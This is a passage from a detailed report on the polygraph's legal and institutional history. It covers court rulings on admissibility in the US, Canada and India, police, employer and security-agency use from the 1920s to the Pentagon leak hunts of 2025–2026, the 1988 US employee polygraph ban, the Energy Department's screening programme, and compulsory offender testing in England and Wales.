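The state later wrote detailed conditions into its rules of evidence. The examiner must have suitable experience, score the charts numerically, record the session and run the questions at least three times. Anyone who wants to use a result must tell the other side in advance. They must also disclose any other polygraph tests the witness has taken on the same matter, which makes it harder to hide failed tests. In *Lee v. Martinez* (2004), the state's supreme court considered abolishing the rule after the National Research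 Council's critical review, but kept it. The judges decided that the comparison question test was reliable enough for a jury to hear about, and that cross-examination could expose its weaknesses.

These conditions can prevent careless testing and selective reporting, but they don't provide the missing evidence about how often a properly conducted test is wrong in real cases.

### Daubert asks about error rates

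In 1993 the US Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule in federal courts. *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* concerned a drug for morning sickness that two families blamed for birth defects. The Court ruled that judges must check for themselves that scientific testimony is relevant and reliable. By "reliable" it meant roughly what scientists call valid. It listed five factors that a judge may consider:

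- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published the work
- the known or potential error rate
- whether standards govern how people use the technique
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

General acceptance thus became one consideration among several, which made an automatic ban on polygraph results harder to defend. In *United States v. Posado* (1995), a federal appeals court in the South dropped its ban and told trial judges to examine the evidence in each case. Other appeals courts followed, though some kept their bans. Many states continued to use *Frye*.

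Courts seldom admitted polygraph results under the new *Daubert* approach either. In *United States v. Cordoba* (1999), another federal appeals court upheld a trial judge who had applied the *Daubert* factors and excluded polygraph evidence. The judge found that researchers had tested the polygraph and published their results, but that its real-world error rate was unknown, no controlling standards governed its use, and scientists did not generally accept it for use in court. Judges could also exclude a result because it might mislead the jury or waste time. Weiss and colleagues note that courts have rejected lie detection by brain scan under both *Frye* and *Daubert*.

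### Scheffer and the right to present a defence

In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court considered whether a complete ban is unfair to a defendant who has passed a polygraph test. Edward Scheffer, an airman who worked as an informant for Air Force drug investigators, gave a urine sample and then took a polygraph test from an Air Force examiner. The examiner found no sign of deception when Scheffer denied using drugs, but the urine contained methamphetamine. At his court-martial, Scheffer said he had not knowingly taken the drug and wanted to use the polygraph result to support his account. A military rule prohibited all polygraph evidence, and he argued that the rule violated his constitutional right to present a defence.

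The Supreme Court upheld the ban by eight votes to one. All eight agreed that the military could exclude the results because scientists and courts were still divided about their reliability. Justice Clarence Thomas and three others in the majority added that the ban protected the jury's role in judging witnesses and avoided side disputes about the test.

The other four justices in the majority did not join those parts of the opinion. In a separate opinion, Justice Anthony Kennedy doubted that a total ban was wise and suggested that a later case might present a stronger reason to admit the evidence. He also saw a tension between the ban and the government's heavy reliance on polygraphs for security decisions. Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, pressed this point further, noting that the government had trained the examiner and used such tests extensively, but then told the court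 that they were too unreliable for a defendant to use. He thought jurors could weigh the result as they do other imperfect evidence.

Stevens identified a real inconsistency, which a government can resolve either by admitting polygraph results at courts-martial or by relying on them less elsewhere. If the test is too weak for a court-martial, that may be a reason to choose the second option. *Scheffer* allows governments to ban polygraph evidence but does not require them to.

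### Confessions slip through

A ban on polygraph results does not usually stop prosecutors from using what a suspect tells the examiner. In *Wyrick v. Fields* (1982), a soldier accused of rape requested a polygraph test and signed a waiver of his right to silence. After the test, the examiner told him that it showed some deceit and asked him to explain. The soldier admitted having sex with the woman but said she had consented. The US Supreme Court held that the examiner did not have to warn him of his rights again before asking.

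Wisconsin courts exclude polygraph results and anything the suspect says during the examination, but they may admit statements from a later interview if they consider it a separate event. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Confessions* (2003) describes a case in which officers disconnected a man from the machine, moved him to another room and had him acknowledge that the test was over. He confessed in an interview that began an hour later, and an appeals court ruled that the jury could hear the confession. Even after changing rooms, he may still have believed that the test had exposed him.

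Wisconsin juries may hear that someone offered to take a polygraph test, although the result remains inadmissible. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *§ 904.01, Relevance* (2004), an offer can support a person's credibility if he believed that the test was possible, accurate and admissible.

Under these rules, as Weiss and colleagues point out, jurors may hear a confession without learning that the police used a polygraph to get it. A defendant who wants to explain why he confessed may have to tell them that he took the test and that the examiner said he had failed. Jeffrey Deskovic, a 16-year-old in New York State, confessed to a rape and murder in 1990 after an examiner told him he had failed. A jury convicted him, although DNA from the crime did not match his. He spent almost 16 years in prison before a new DNA comparison identified the killer.

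### Canada and India

Canada's Supreme Court excluded polygraph results in *R. v. Béland* (1987), when two men accused of plotting a robbery wanted to take a test to support their testimony. The majority said its decision did not depend on the polygraph's inaccuracy, so better science would not change the result. Long-standing rules already prevented parties from calling witnesses merely to vouch for another witness's honesty, and jurors could judge honesty without an expert. But in *R. v. Oickle* (2000), the same court allowed prosecutors to use a man's confession to several arsons, made after he failed a police polygraph test. It held that exaggerating the test's accuracy did not by itself make a confession involuntary.

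India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that the police could not force anyone to undergo a polygraph test, a brain-activity test or questioning under a "truth drug", because compulsion would violate the right against self-incrimination and personal liberty. Even when someone consents, the result is not admissible, but prosecutors may use evidence that a voluntary test helps the police find, such as a hidden weapon. In *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar* (2025), the court applied these limits to overturn a lower court's order accepting a police plan to use truth drugs on all the accused in a case. It added that an accused person may ask to take such a test at a suitable stage of the trial, but has no absolute right to one.

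## Why did police, employers and security agencies adopt the polygraph anyway?

The rulings against polygraph evidence applied only to trials. A detective could still use the machine in an interview room, and a manager could use it on a job applicant, without having to show that it was accurate. They wanted a confession or a reason to turn somebody away, and a test that was often wrong could still provide either.

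### A humane alternative to beatings

In the 1920s some American police forces got confessions by beating suspects, burning them with cigarettes or keeping them awake. August Vollmer, the police chief of Berkeley, California, thought science could make questioning more accurate and free of cruelty. In 1920 John Larson, who had just earned a doctorate in physiology, joined Vollmer's force. By 1921 Larson had built on Marston's blood pressure test to make a machine that continuously recorded pulse, blood pressure and breathing during questioning. The San Francisco Examiner declared that "All liars, regardless of cleverness, are doomed."

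Larson found an alarming error rate as he tested the machine, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Creator of One of the First 'Lie Detectors'*, and he later called the machine his "Frankenstein's monster". He published his research in scientific journals, tried to standardise the interview and publicly questioned whether courts should hear the results.

Leonarde Keeler, another Berkeley policeman, patented his version of the polygraph in 1931, controlled who could buy it and marketed it to businesses and government. The National Research Council notes that he did not systematically submit his method to peer review, though he tried to get courts to admit the results with himself as expert witness. He also wanted examiners to have more freedom in questioning people, because he saw the machine as an aid to interrogation.

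Keeler's approach produced more confessions. The historian Ken Alder, in *The Lie Detectors*, describes surveys from the 1930s in which Keeler and his followers got confessions from 60 percent of the people they accused of lying. The Indiana State Police, whose examiner had trained under Larson, got confessions from 6 percent. Larson forbade his trainees to bluff. The instruments were much alike, so the questioning probably explains most of the gap, although the police forces may also have tested different kinds of suspects. Alder leaves open how many of the confessions were true, but a police chief who compared the two schools by their confession rates would still have chosen Keeler's.

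Police reformers had a good argument for the polygraph, since a suspect is better off taking a test than being beaten. But a police chief can forbid beatings without buying a polygraph, and a test that is more humane than the old methods isn't necessarily accurate.

### Selling the test to employers

In the 1930s Keeler persuaded company managers to use the polygraph to judge their employees' loyalty. Other makers brought out sleeker machines, and examiners went on to test millions of people. Private testing continued on a large scale until 1988, when Congress generally banned private employers from requiring polygraph tests.

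A calculation shows why an employer might have found the test worthwhile. Suppose 100 people apply for jobs, ten of them would steal, and the test has the average accuracy that Honts and colleagues calculated, which is generous for screening. The test flags about nine of the thieves and 14 of the 90 honest applicants. The employer turns away all 23 and hires from the other 77, of whom only about one is a thief.

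The errors harm the 14 honest applicants, who lose the job, and the employer never finds out that they were honest. An employer whose examiner did no better than guessing would not discover this either, because rejected applicants have no chance to show how they would have behaved. To learn whether the test was working, the employer would have to hire some people regardless of their results and compare the behavior of those who failed with that of those who passed.

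### Oak Ridge

Keeler also took the polygraph into national security. In 1946 he began testing workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government processed uranium for atomic bombs. By the National Research Council's account, he questioned all 690 employees of one contractor, from executives to labourers. The programme tested people when they were hired, at intervals while they worked there and when they left. The tests were officially voluntary, but very few people dared to refuse, and many employees lost their jobs as a result. Alder has elsewhere put the number tested at 18,000, all the residents of the town, so the programme's size is uncertain.

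Sapirie (1947), who headed the operations division, argued for the polygraph in a secret memo from the programme's second year, *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph*. He wanted the test to discourage people from stealing enriched uranium, as "an added threat of discovery", and rejected using it merely to repeat the FBI's checks on employees' loyalty. He would support it only if a report showed that the tests had controlled theft at one of the plants.

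That condition was sensible because an agency can check whether the polygraph deters theft by counting thefts. But Sapirie also expected the polygraph to let loyal employees prove their innocence and to identify the thieves if uranium did go missing. That requires a valid test, and he gave no evidence that the polygraph was valid.

Scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the Oak Ridge site, later wanted further study of the polygraph before the commission considered using it everywhere. The Oak Ridge programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion, but testing continued elsewhere in the government. During the Cold War, the State Department used polygraphs to force out gay employees and people it suspected of Communist sympathies.

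### Leaks and spy scandals create demand

On 7 January 1982, senior Pentagon officials heard at a private meeting that President Reagan's rearmament plan might cost $750 billion more than the $1.5 trillion budgeted. The Washington Post reported it the next day. Frank Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary and a former deputy director of the CIA, took a polygraph test and asked the others at the meeting to do the same. About 25 officials took it, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. *25 Take Lie Tests as Pentagon Seeks Disclosure Source* (Halloran, 1982) reported that the tests had not found the leaker and that officials had little hope of doing so.

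The Pentagon then accused John Tillson, its director of manpower management, who had failed three tests. In March it told him it intended to dismiss him. George Wilson, who had reported the story, wrote to the defense secretary that Tillson was not his source. Senior colleagues protested, and a senator sent the Pentagon an analysis by Senate lawyers of the flaws in its case. In May the Pentagon settled for a letter of reprimand and let Tillson keep his job and security clearances, as The Washington Post's *Pentagon Decides Just to Reprimand Suspected Leaker* (1982) reported.

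If Wilson was telling the truth, all three failures were false positives. Repeating the test gave little protection because whatever made Tillson react the first time, such as fear of losing his career, was still present when he was retested. He escaped dismissal with the help of a reporter, a senator and a lawyer. Few employees who fail a polygraph have that kind of help, and people accused of hiding a secret can seldom prove that they aren't.

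Despite the failed search, Reagan issued the White House directive *Safeguarding National Security Information* in March 1983. It ordered agencies to change their rules so that they could require employees with access to classified information to take a polygraph test in a leak investigation. Anyone who refused could face "appropriate adverse consequences". The questions had to be limited to the leak under investigation, and agencies were not to rely on the results "to the exclusion of other information". The second limit is a weak safeguard, since an agency can satisfy it by adding almost any other evidence to a failed test.

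Congress delayed the directive and asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether the test was valid. By early 1984 the administration had retreated, according to Time's *Big Brother backs down*. But after a series of espionage cases, Reagan signed a new order in November 1985 that made polygraph tests part of the clearance process for officials with access to national secrets. Secretary of State George Shultz said he would leave the government the minute it told him he was not trusted. Reagan then announced that neither he nor Shultz would have to take the test (Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Exempts Himself and Shultz From Lie Test*), and the administration narrowed the order.

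The Pentagon dismissed Michael Pillsbury, an assistant undersecretary of defense, in April 1986 after he failed a polygraph test about leaked information on missiles for anticommunist rebels (Omang, 1986, *Justice Dept. Probing Fired Defense Official*).

Later scandals had the same effect. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003) describes how the department began developing its screening programme in 1999, after Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, came under suspicion of spying. In 2012, after press reports about secret operations against al-Qaeda and Iran, the director of national intelligence expanded polygraph testing to "help detect and deter potential leakers", according to POGO's *Intelligence chief uses unreliable lie detector technology to plug media leaks*. After a scandal, officials have to show that they are doing something. They can order polygraph tests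 within days, whereas better control over who sees which documents takes longer and attracts less notice.

### Ames passes twice

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet operations, began selling secrets to the KGB in April 1985. That June he gave it the names of more than ten people who were secretly working for the CIA and the FBI. The Soviet authorities executed several of the people he betrayed.

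In May 1986 Ames took a routine polygraph test, his first in ten years. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had ever tried to recruit him. Ames said that his work involved recruiting Soviets and that he worried they might approach him in his next post, in Rome. The examiner accepted this, ran the questions again and passed him, describing him as "bright [and] direct".

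Ames passed again in April 1991. By then a colleague had reported that he was living beyond his salary, and the agency knew of several large cash transactions. He had bought a house for $540,000 in cash. A background investigation raised more questions about his spending, but the CIA Inspector General found that nobody had passed the information to the polygraph examiners. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, after investigators matched his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official and found an incriminating note in his rubbish.

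The CIA Inspector General put most of the blame for the delay in catching Ames on managers who gave the search for the spy too little attention and too few people. But the two polygraph tests Ames passed also gave the agency false reassurance, while his bank records gave it reason to suspect him. The CIA learned that the tests had failed only because it caught him by other means. An agency never learns about spies who pass the test and are never caught, so its own records overstate the test's accuracy.

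Difficulty with the polygraph also drew attention to the wrong person. In 1988 the CIA investigated another employee in Ames's division, who had trouble passing the tests and was spending more than his salary. The money turned out to come from his spouse's inheritance. The inquiry took a year and occupied the only investigator assigned to find the spy.

When the FBI reread Ames's 1986 charts in 1993, it saw signs of deception that the CIA examiner had missed or explained away. The CIA Inspector General also blamed a decline in the agency's polygraph programme and criticised the agency for not making full use of the test. Those criticisms may be fair, but the FBI's readers already had reason to suspect Ames, which makes it easier to find deception in a chart. Anyone who wants to keep the polygraph can explain a missed spy as one examiner's mistake. In an opening statement at a Senate Intelligence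 Committee hearing, a speaker instead complained of "over reliance on the polygraph". Ames said that a person could beat the test by being confident and friendly with the examiner.

The people best placed to study such failures often worked for the agencies that gave the tests. Garwood (1985), the head of the National Security Agency's polygraph research laboratory, told a conference of examiners that hiring generally depends on a system of decisions, not on one polygraph result. Agencies should hire this way, but doing so also spreads responsibility for a wrong decision so widely that nobody may trace it back to the test. Examiners have little reason to try, because their jobs depend on the polygraph.

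### Deterrence and admissions

Agencies argue that the polygraph can be useful without being very accurate. Richard Stilwell, a retired general who defended wider testing at the Pentagon in the 1980s, put its accuracy at between 75 and 90 percent, according to Time's *To Catch a Mole*. He said that people who failed would only lose access to sensitive information while investigators looked further, but losing access is a serious penalty for someone whose job is handling secrets.

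Ames's case provides some support for the claim that testing deters spies. He later said that he might not have started spying in April 1985 if he had known he would have to take a polygraph test the next year. But he passed the test despite being "very anxious and tremendously worried" about it, and he went on spying for almost eight more years. The threat of a test may deter people who have never taken one more than it deters people who have lied and passed.

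The argument that polygraphs produce admissions is also partly right. Thomas Mauriello, a former Defense Department agent who has given about 1,200 tests, told NPR (in a report republished by Michigan Public) that the polygraph works best at getting people to confess or disclose something. He said that more people had confessed to him before he attached the sensors. Those confessions are a real benefit, but they came before the machine had measured anything.

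An admission doesn't always make an agency safer, either. In 1983 the CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard, who was preparing for a post in Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. He was bitter about losing his job, and he gave the KGB what he already knew about the agency's operations there. The CIA had used the polygraph to identify an unsuitable employee, but the way it acted on the result contributed to his betrayal.

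An agency would have to compare similar offices that do and don't use polygraph tests to find out whether deterrence and admissions justify them, counting leaks, resignations and false accusations as well as confessions. Even a favourable result would support only the practice of testing. If the benefit comes from people's belief in the machine, it doesn't justify dismissing someone because their chart suggests deception.

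### The Pentagon's leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Pentagon opened an investigation into leaks and said it might use polygraphs. Anyone it identified as a leaker would be referred for criminal prosecution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon is latest agency to announce leak investigation* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's team began testing people around him in April. One military aide got an inconclusive result and later became a senior adviser. Hegseth also threatened to test two top officers. The tests stopped that spring after another adviser, Patrick Weaver, complained to the White House that he might be next, according to Lamothe and Nakashima's *Hegseth team told to stop polygraph tests after complaint to White House*. As with Shultz in 1985, the objection that stopped the tests came from someone with access to the president's circle.

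The pause did not last. In October, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) published details of draft Pentagon memos proposing nondisclosure agreements for more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which plans military operations, along with random polygraph tests. If all 5,000 took a test with the profession's own average false positive rate of about 16 percent, roughly 800 innocent people would fail. Alan Saquella, a polygraph examiner who considers the test a useful investigative tool, had already warned that "just randomly pulling people" wastes resources and damages morale.

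In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff over reports that the war with Iran had left the United States short of munitions. They asked whether the staff had given journalists unauthorised information, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (2026). Those tested included some of the military's highest-ranking officials, though not the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026)). Analysts and officials said leak investigations rarely involve testing on this scale, according to The New Region's *Top US military officials face lie-detectors in leak hunt* (2026). The Pentagon would not discuss the tests but said protecting classified information was critical to the security of the country and its troops.

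These tests have a better chance of working than random screening because they concern a known leak. But if one of the 50 people tested was the leaker and the test was as accurate as the profession's averages, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker probably would too. Someone who failed would have about a one in ten chance of being the leaker. If the leaker worked in another office, everyone who failed would be innocent.

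## What happened when legislatures banned, required or licensed polygraph testing?

Congress passed the main American law against lie detectors in 1988 to stop private employers from testing their workers. The law does not apply to the government, so it did not protect the Joint Staff members whom investigators tested in August 2026. In 1999 Congress ordered the Energy Department to test thousands of people with access to nuclear secrets. The British Parliament allowed ministers in 2007 to make polygraph tests a condition of some offenders' release from prison in England and Wales. None of these laws made testing depend on the polygraph's error rate.

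### The 1988 ban

The *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyzer "or any other similar device", mechanical or electrical, used to judge whether a person is honest. Congress did not have AI software in mind, and whether the definition covers it is open to argument.

The Labor Department's rule under the Act, which FindLaw reproduces, covers any system that analyses stress in the voice, even if nobody uses it to give an explicit opinion on honesty. But the rule doesn't cover written honesty tests, so an employer who had to give up the polygraph could switch to a questionnaire, even if it was no more accurate.

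Private employers may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test. They may not ask about the results of a test somebody else gave, or punish a worker for refusing or failing one. A worker can sue within three years for reinstatement and lost pay, and the Labor Secretary can fine an employer up to $10,000. Workers cannot sign these rights away except to settle a dispute that has already begun. Congress avoided the question of whether a worker's consent was real, which had been doubtful at Oak Ridge, by forbidding employers even to suggest a test.

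The largest exemption covers every federal, state and local government as an employer. Federal agencies may also test many employees of private contractors for counterintelligence, including people whose duties involve top secret information. Federal employees had to rely instead on a memorandum from President Lyndon Johnson that limited polygraph testing in the executive branch. The Energy Department decided in 1999 that its screening programme fell within the memorandum's exceptions. According to Cumming, about ten years later the outgoing Bush administration issued a legal opinion that the memorandum no longer bound agencies.

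Private employers may use the polygraph in three situations:

- An employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects them. The employer must first set out the grounds in a signed statement.
- Security firms may test applicants for jobs guarding places such as nuclear power stations and water supplies, or guarding cash and other valuables.
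- Companies that make or sell controlled drugs may test applicants who would handle them, and employees who had access when drugs go missing.

These exemptions cover only polygraph tests, so a private employer may not use a voice stress analyzer even to investigate a theft. The federal exemptions allow lie detectors of any kind.

The exemption for investigations fits the evidence best, because requiring reasonable suspicion raises the proportion of tested employees who are guilty. Suppose employers test 300 suspected employees and 100 of them are guilty. With the average accuracy that Honts and colleagues calculated, about 88 guilty employees and 32 innocent ones would fail, so 73 percent of those who failed would be guilty. Congress also let security firms and drug companies, where a bad hire could do the most harm, screen applicants without any known event to ask about. There is almost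 no evidence that the test is accurate for that use.

### Safeguards for private employees

Where the Act permits a test, it regulates the procedure closely. The employer must give written notice of the time and place and of the right to consult a lawyer. The person must be told about any camera or two-way mirror, see the questions in advance, and be free to stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, opinions on race, politics, sexual behavior or trade unions, and may not conduct the test if a doctor has given written evidence of a condition that might distort the responses. Before taking any action against the person, the employer must interview them again and give them the examiner's conclusions, the questions and the charts.

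Examiners may give no more than five tests a day, and each must last at least 90 minutes. They need a $50,000 bond or equivalent insurance, and a licence where the state requires one. They must base their opinion on the charts alone and may not recommend whether to hire or dismiss anyone.

These rules prevent rushed and humiliating tests, and they let an accused employee take the charts to another expert. But that expert can show only that the examiner misread the charts, not that an innocent employee reacted out of fear.

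The Act gives limited protection against relying on a bad result. In an investigation, an employer may not punish someone for failing or refusing a test without "additional supporting evidence", but the evidence that justified the test can meet that requirement. If a storeroom clerk had access to missing goods and his employer had reasonable grounds to suspect him, the employer can dismiss him for failing the test without finding anything new. Anything he admits during the test can also count as additional evidence. When security firms and drug companies screen applicants, the Act bars them only from basing a decision solely on a failed or refused test.

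### Congress orders the Energy Department to test

The Energy Department's programme grew out of alarm over spying at Los Alamos. In February 1998 President Clinton told the department to strengthen its defences and consider measures including polygraph screening. The numbers that followed, mostly from Cumming, show how far Congress and the department disagreed about who needed testing.

| Date | Decision | People covered |
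|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | The department begins screening | about 800 |
| August 1999 | The department proposes to include contractors | 3,000 |
| October 1999 | Congress orders testing | 13,000 |
| December 1999 | The energy secretary says fewer tests are enough | 800 |
| October 2000 | Congress expands its order | about 20,000 |
| September 2003 | The deputy secretary recommends a cut | about 4,500, plus random tests |
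| October 2006 | A new rule takes effect | 2,000 to 2,500 expected in 2006–07 |

The department held hearings on its August 1999 proposal in Washington and at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Eighty-seven people spoke, and the department received 105 written comments. Many argued that polygraph screening had no scientific basis or would drive away good scientists.

Before the department had replied, Congress settled the matter in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000*. Section 3154 barred the energy secretary from letting anyone into certain high-risk programmes until they had taken a polygraph test, and required another test at least every five years. The department's final rule, the *Polygraph Examination Regulation* (1999), stated that the department was "no longer free to act favorably" on general objections to the test's reliability. It took the same view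 of objections to testing in programmes that the department had listed itself but Congress had not mentioned.

The department still answered objections to its procedures, and it complained that the critics had offered no supporting scientific information. But the department, which wanted to use the test, offered no error rate for screening either. It also rejected the concealed information test, saying that the comparison question test was more standardised and easier to use with a varied workforce. A better reason for rejecting it was that a screening examiner has no known crime to ask about.

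Congress had seen the danger of false positives, and Section 3154 required procedures for identifying them. It also forbade the department to punish anyone solely for a bodily reaction to a question, unless the department first made "reasonable efforts" to find out by other means whether the answer was true. Those efforts could fail, since an innocent employee may have no way to prove that he never passed on a secret, and the wording did not clearly protect him if they did.

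Energy Secretary Bill Richardson announced in December 1999 that polygraph testing of about 800 people would be enough, and said he would ask Congress to change the law. Congress instead extended testing to everyone at the department with access to a category of highly classified intelligence. Pincus (2000) reported in *Energy Dept. Polygraph Program Expanded* that Congress had rejected pleas from department officials, and that State Department employees with the same access did not have to take the test.

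### A scientific review and a partial retreat

In December 2001 Congress told the department to write a rule for a new polygraph programme and to "take into account" the review that the National Research Council was then conducting. The department had to propose the rule within six months of receiving the review. The old mandate would lapse 30 days after the energy secretary certified that the new rule was fully in force.

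The automatic repeal let officials end the old requirements without another vote in Congress. They had to consider the review but did not have to follow it. The review concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, but in April 2003 the department proposed keeping the existing programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the fight against terrorism in defence of the proposal. He also argued that the programme already followed the review's advice, because the department treated a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

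Most of the public comments were critical. Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. Senator Jeff Bingaman warned that an inaccurate test could create false confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the committee that oversaw the department, asked it to reconsider.

Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow reviewed the policy and told the committee that September that he would recommend large cuts to compulsory screening, keeping it only for people with regular access to the most sensitive information. About 6,000 others would be eligible for random tests. In his testimony, *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy* (2003), he described "something almost talismanic" about polygraphs and accepted many of the review's concerns.

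McSlarrow defended the remaining tests by comparing a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. A tip may be mistaken or malicious, but agencies investigate it instead of ignoring it or assuming it is true, and he thought they should do the same with a failed polygraph. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a tip usually contains something to check, such as a meeting or a payment, whereas a failed screening test gives investigators only the broad question that drew a reaction.

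He had also read classified summaries from other agencies. By his account, polygraph screening had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and led employees to admit secret contacts with foreign intelligence officers. These could be important successes, but a list of them doesn't show how many spies passed or how many innocent people failed.

McSlarrow also found an oddity in the existing safeguards. They prohibited "adverse personnel action" based solely on a polygraph result, but the department used screening to decide who could see secret information, not who could keep a job. He recommended extending the prohibition to decisions about access, and the department did so.

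### The 2006 rule

The department published a revised proposal in January 2005 and received comments from ten sources, only one of which supported its reliance on the polygraph. It replied that it had no power to abandon the test, because Congress had ordered a new polygraph programme and not merely a new security programme. The final rule, from the Department of Energy (2006), ended general screening without a specific cause. Everyone in the most sensitive posts would still undergo a security review every five years, but a polygraph test would follow only in five situations:

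- The review raised concerns about hidden foreign ties.
- Another agency required a test before sharing its work with the employee.
- Another agency asked for a test before the employee transferred there.
- The department selected the employee at random.
- The department was investigating a specific incident with a possible foreign link.

Random selection fits poorly with the idea of a specific cause, because an employee picked by a computer is no more likely to be a spy than anyone else in the pool, and the examiner still has no known event to ask about. The department justified random tests as a deterrent, and the National Research Council had accepted deterrence as a possible benefit. But random tests are still screening tests, with the same false positives.

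The final rule forbade the department to take away a job, or recommend taking away access, solely because of a failed or inconclusive test. Examiners also stopped reporting "deception indicated" and instead reported a "significant response", which describes what the instrument records. But the department had to take away access to the protected information from any employee who refused the test, so refusing carried a more certain penalty than failing.

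The rule required video and audio recordings of every examination, but the department would not routinely give employees a copy. They could request one under the freedom of information or privacy laws, whereas the 1988 Act entitles private employees to the charts. The department also rejected calls for an independent board to oversee the tests. It relied partly on quality reviews by the Defense Department's polygraph institute, which also trained examiners.

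A note in the U.S. Code dates the certification that triggered the repeal of the old mandate to 31 October 2006. Congress had meanwhile paid $500,000 for a study of new ways to assess people for security purposes. The study found little theory to explain how human reactions relate to deception, and it called for standard methods of comparing techniques. Congress had also asked which agencies should support the research, but Cumming found no recommendation on this in the study.

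The polygraph requirement has lasted longer than the old mandate and the scandal that produced it. In December 2025 Congress moved it to another part of the federal code, where it appears as *Department of Energy counterintelligence polygraph program* (2025). The Department of Energy must still run a polygraph programme and consider the review published in 2003 when it writes the rules, but it has no similar duty to consider later research. Unlike an older version in the U.S. Code, the current text also allows the rules to cover employees with dual nationality who need classified information, if there is a counterintelligence investigation.

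### Compulsory tests for offenders in England and Wales

The idea of testing offenders after their release came largely from the United States, where a 2010 survey found that just under 80 percent of community treatment programmes for adult male sex offenders used the polygraph. The British *Offender Management Act 2007* allows ministers to add a polygraph condition to the licence of certain adults released from prison. A licence is the set of rules an offender must follow while serving the rest of a sentence in the community. At first, the power covered people who had served at least part of a sentence of 12 months or more for a sexual offence.

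The tests may be used only to monitor whether the offender is obeying the licence and to improve how probation staff manage the offender. *The Polygraph Rules 2009* limit the relevant questions to the same purposes. If a man's licence forbids contact with children, an examiner can ask whether he has had such contact. But "improving the management" of an offender is broad enough to allow many other questions.

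Section 30 of the Act bars prosecutors from using anything the offender says during the session, or any physical reaction to the questions, in criminal proceedings against that offender. It therefore excludes confessions as well as test results, whereas American courts may admit the confessions.

The offender can still go back to prison for breaking his licence, without a new conviction. Probation staff cannot recall him merely for failing the test, but they can recall him for refusing to attend or for admitting that he broke another condition. An offender who admits meeting a child may therefore be returned to prison for it, even if the admission is not read out in court. Section 30 also does not exclude other evidence that the police may find after learning what he said.

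### What the British evaluations measured

Before making the tests compulsory, the government tried them on volunteers in ten probation areas. The odds of disclosing something useful were 14 times higher for tested offenders than for a comparison group. But people who agree to a polygraph may be unusually willing to talk, and supervisors did not return disclosure forms for about half of the tested offenders.

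Compulsory testing began in the East and West Midlands in April 2009. Gannon, Wood and colleagues compared 332 sex offenders there with 303 in two regions without testing (*The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot*, 2012). They telephoned the offenders' probation officers every three months until December 2011 and got answers from more than 99 percent. The officers reported any new information from an offender that had changed how they supervised, treated or assessed him.

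About 77 percent of the tested offenders made at least one such disclosure, compared with 51 percent of the others. The tested offenders made most of their disclosures during a polygraph session. The difference remained after Gannon and colleagues allowed for how long each offender had been under supervision, and the disclosures were about equally serious in both groups. Officers in the polygraph regions were also more likely to act on what they heard, for example by tightening supervision or warning someone else. Each extra disclosure cost an estimated £556.

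This is better evidence of utility than most polygraph programmes have, because it includes a comparison group and counts what people disclosed without a test. The researchers did not assign offenders at random, so differences between the regions may explain part of the result, although the two groups were similar on the main characteristics that might have distorted the comparison. A more serious problem is that only the tested offenders had an extra interview with a trained examiner, so the study cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of an additional hour or two of questioning.

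It also does not measure accuracy, since the researchers had no independent way to tell who was lying. Offenders who failed their first test made more disclosures than those who passed, but this does not show that the verdicts were correct. A person who has just failed a test is under pressure to explain why, so the failure itself may have prompted the disclosure. The difference disappeared in later tests. By the second test, about 20 percent of offenders failed in each of the groups that officials had rated low, medium and high risk.

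### Extending the tests to other offenders

The government introduced compulsory tests for serious sex offenders throughout England and Wales in 2014. Parliament extended the power to terrorist offenders through the section *Polygraph licence conditions for terrorist offenders* (2021). In the first two years, examiners gave 88 tests to 39 people. Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce, researchers at the Ministry of Justice, studied how the programme operated. With so few people, even a much more ambitious study could not have measured the test's accuracy precisely.

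Parliament was more cautious about domestic abuse. A 2021 law allowed testing only in specified areas for a specified period. The government's *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet* set out a plan to compare about 300 tested offenders with 300 others. Each tested offender would take a first test three months after release and another every six months, or more often after failing. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament, a minister described the pilot, which began in July 2021, as a randomised controlled trial. Assigning offenders at random makes it much easier to tell whether testing changes what they disclose or do, but researchers still can't tell how often the examiner's verdicts are right unless they can find out who lied.

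The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the power again. Since 29 June 2026, ministers have been able to require tests for murderers they consider likely to commit a sexual offence after release. They can also require tests for people who served a sentence for a sexual offence at the same time as a longer sentence for something else. Previously, these people could escape testing because their sentence for the sexual offence had ended before their release.

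The 2026 Act also allows polygraph testing of some offenders whose older crimes were linked to terrorism. As a minister explained in the *Crime and Policing Bill (Twelfth sitting) Debate* (2025), they committed these crimes before courts could formally find a terrorist connection. The justice secretary can now decide that the connection existed, which makes the offender eligible for testing. This closes a gap in the earlier law, but it lets a minister make a judgment that a court would make in a newer case.

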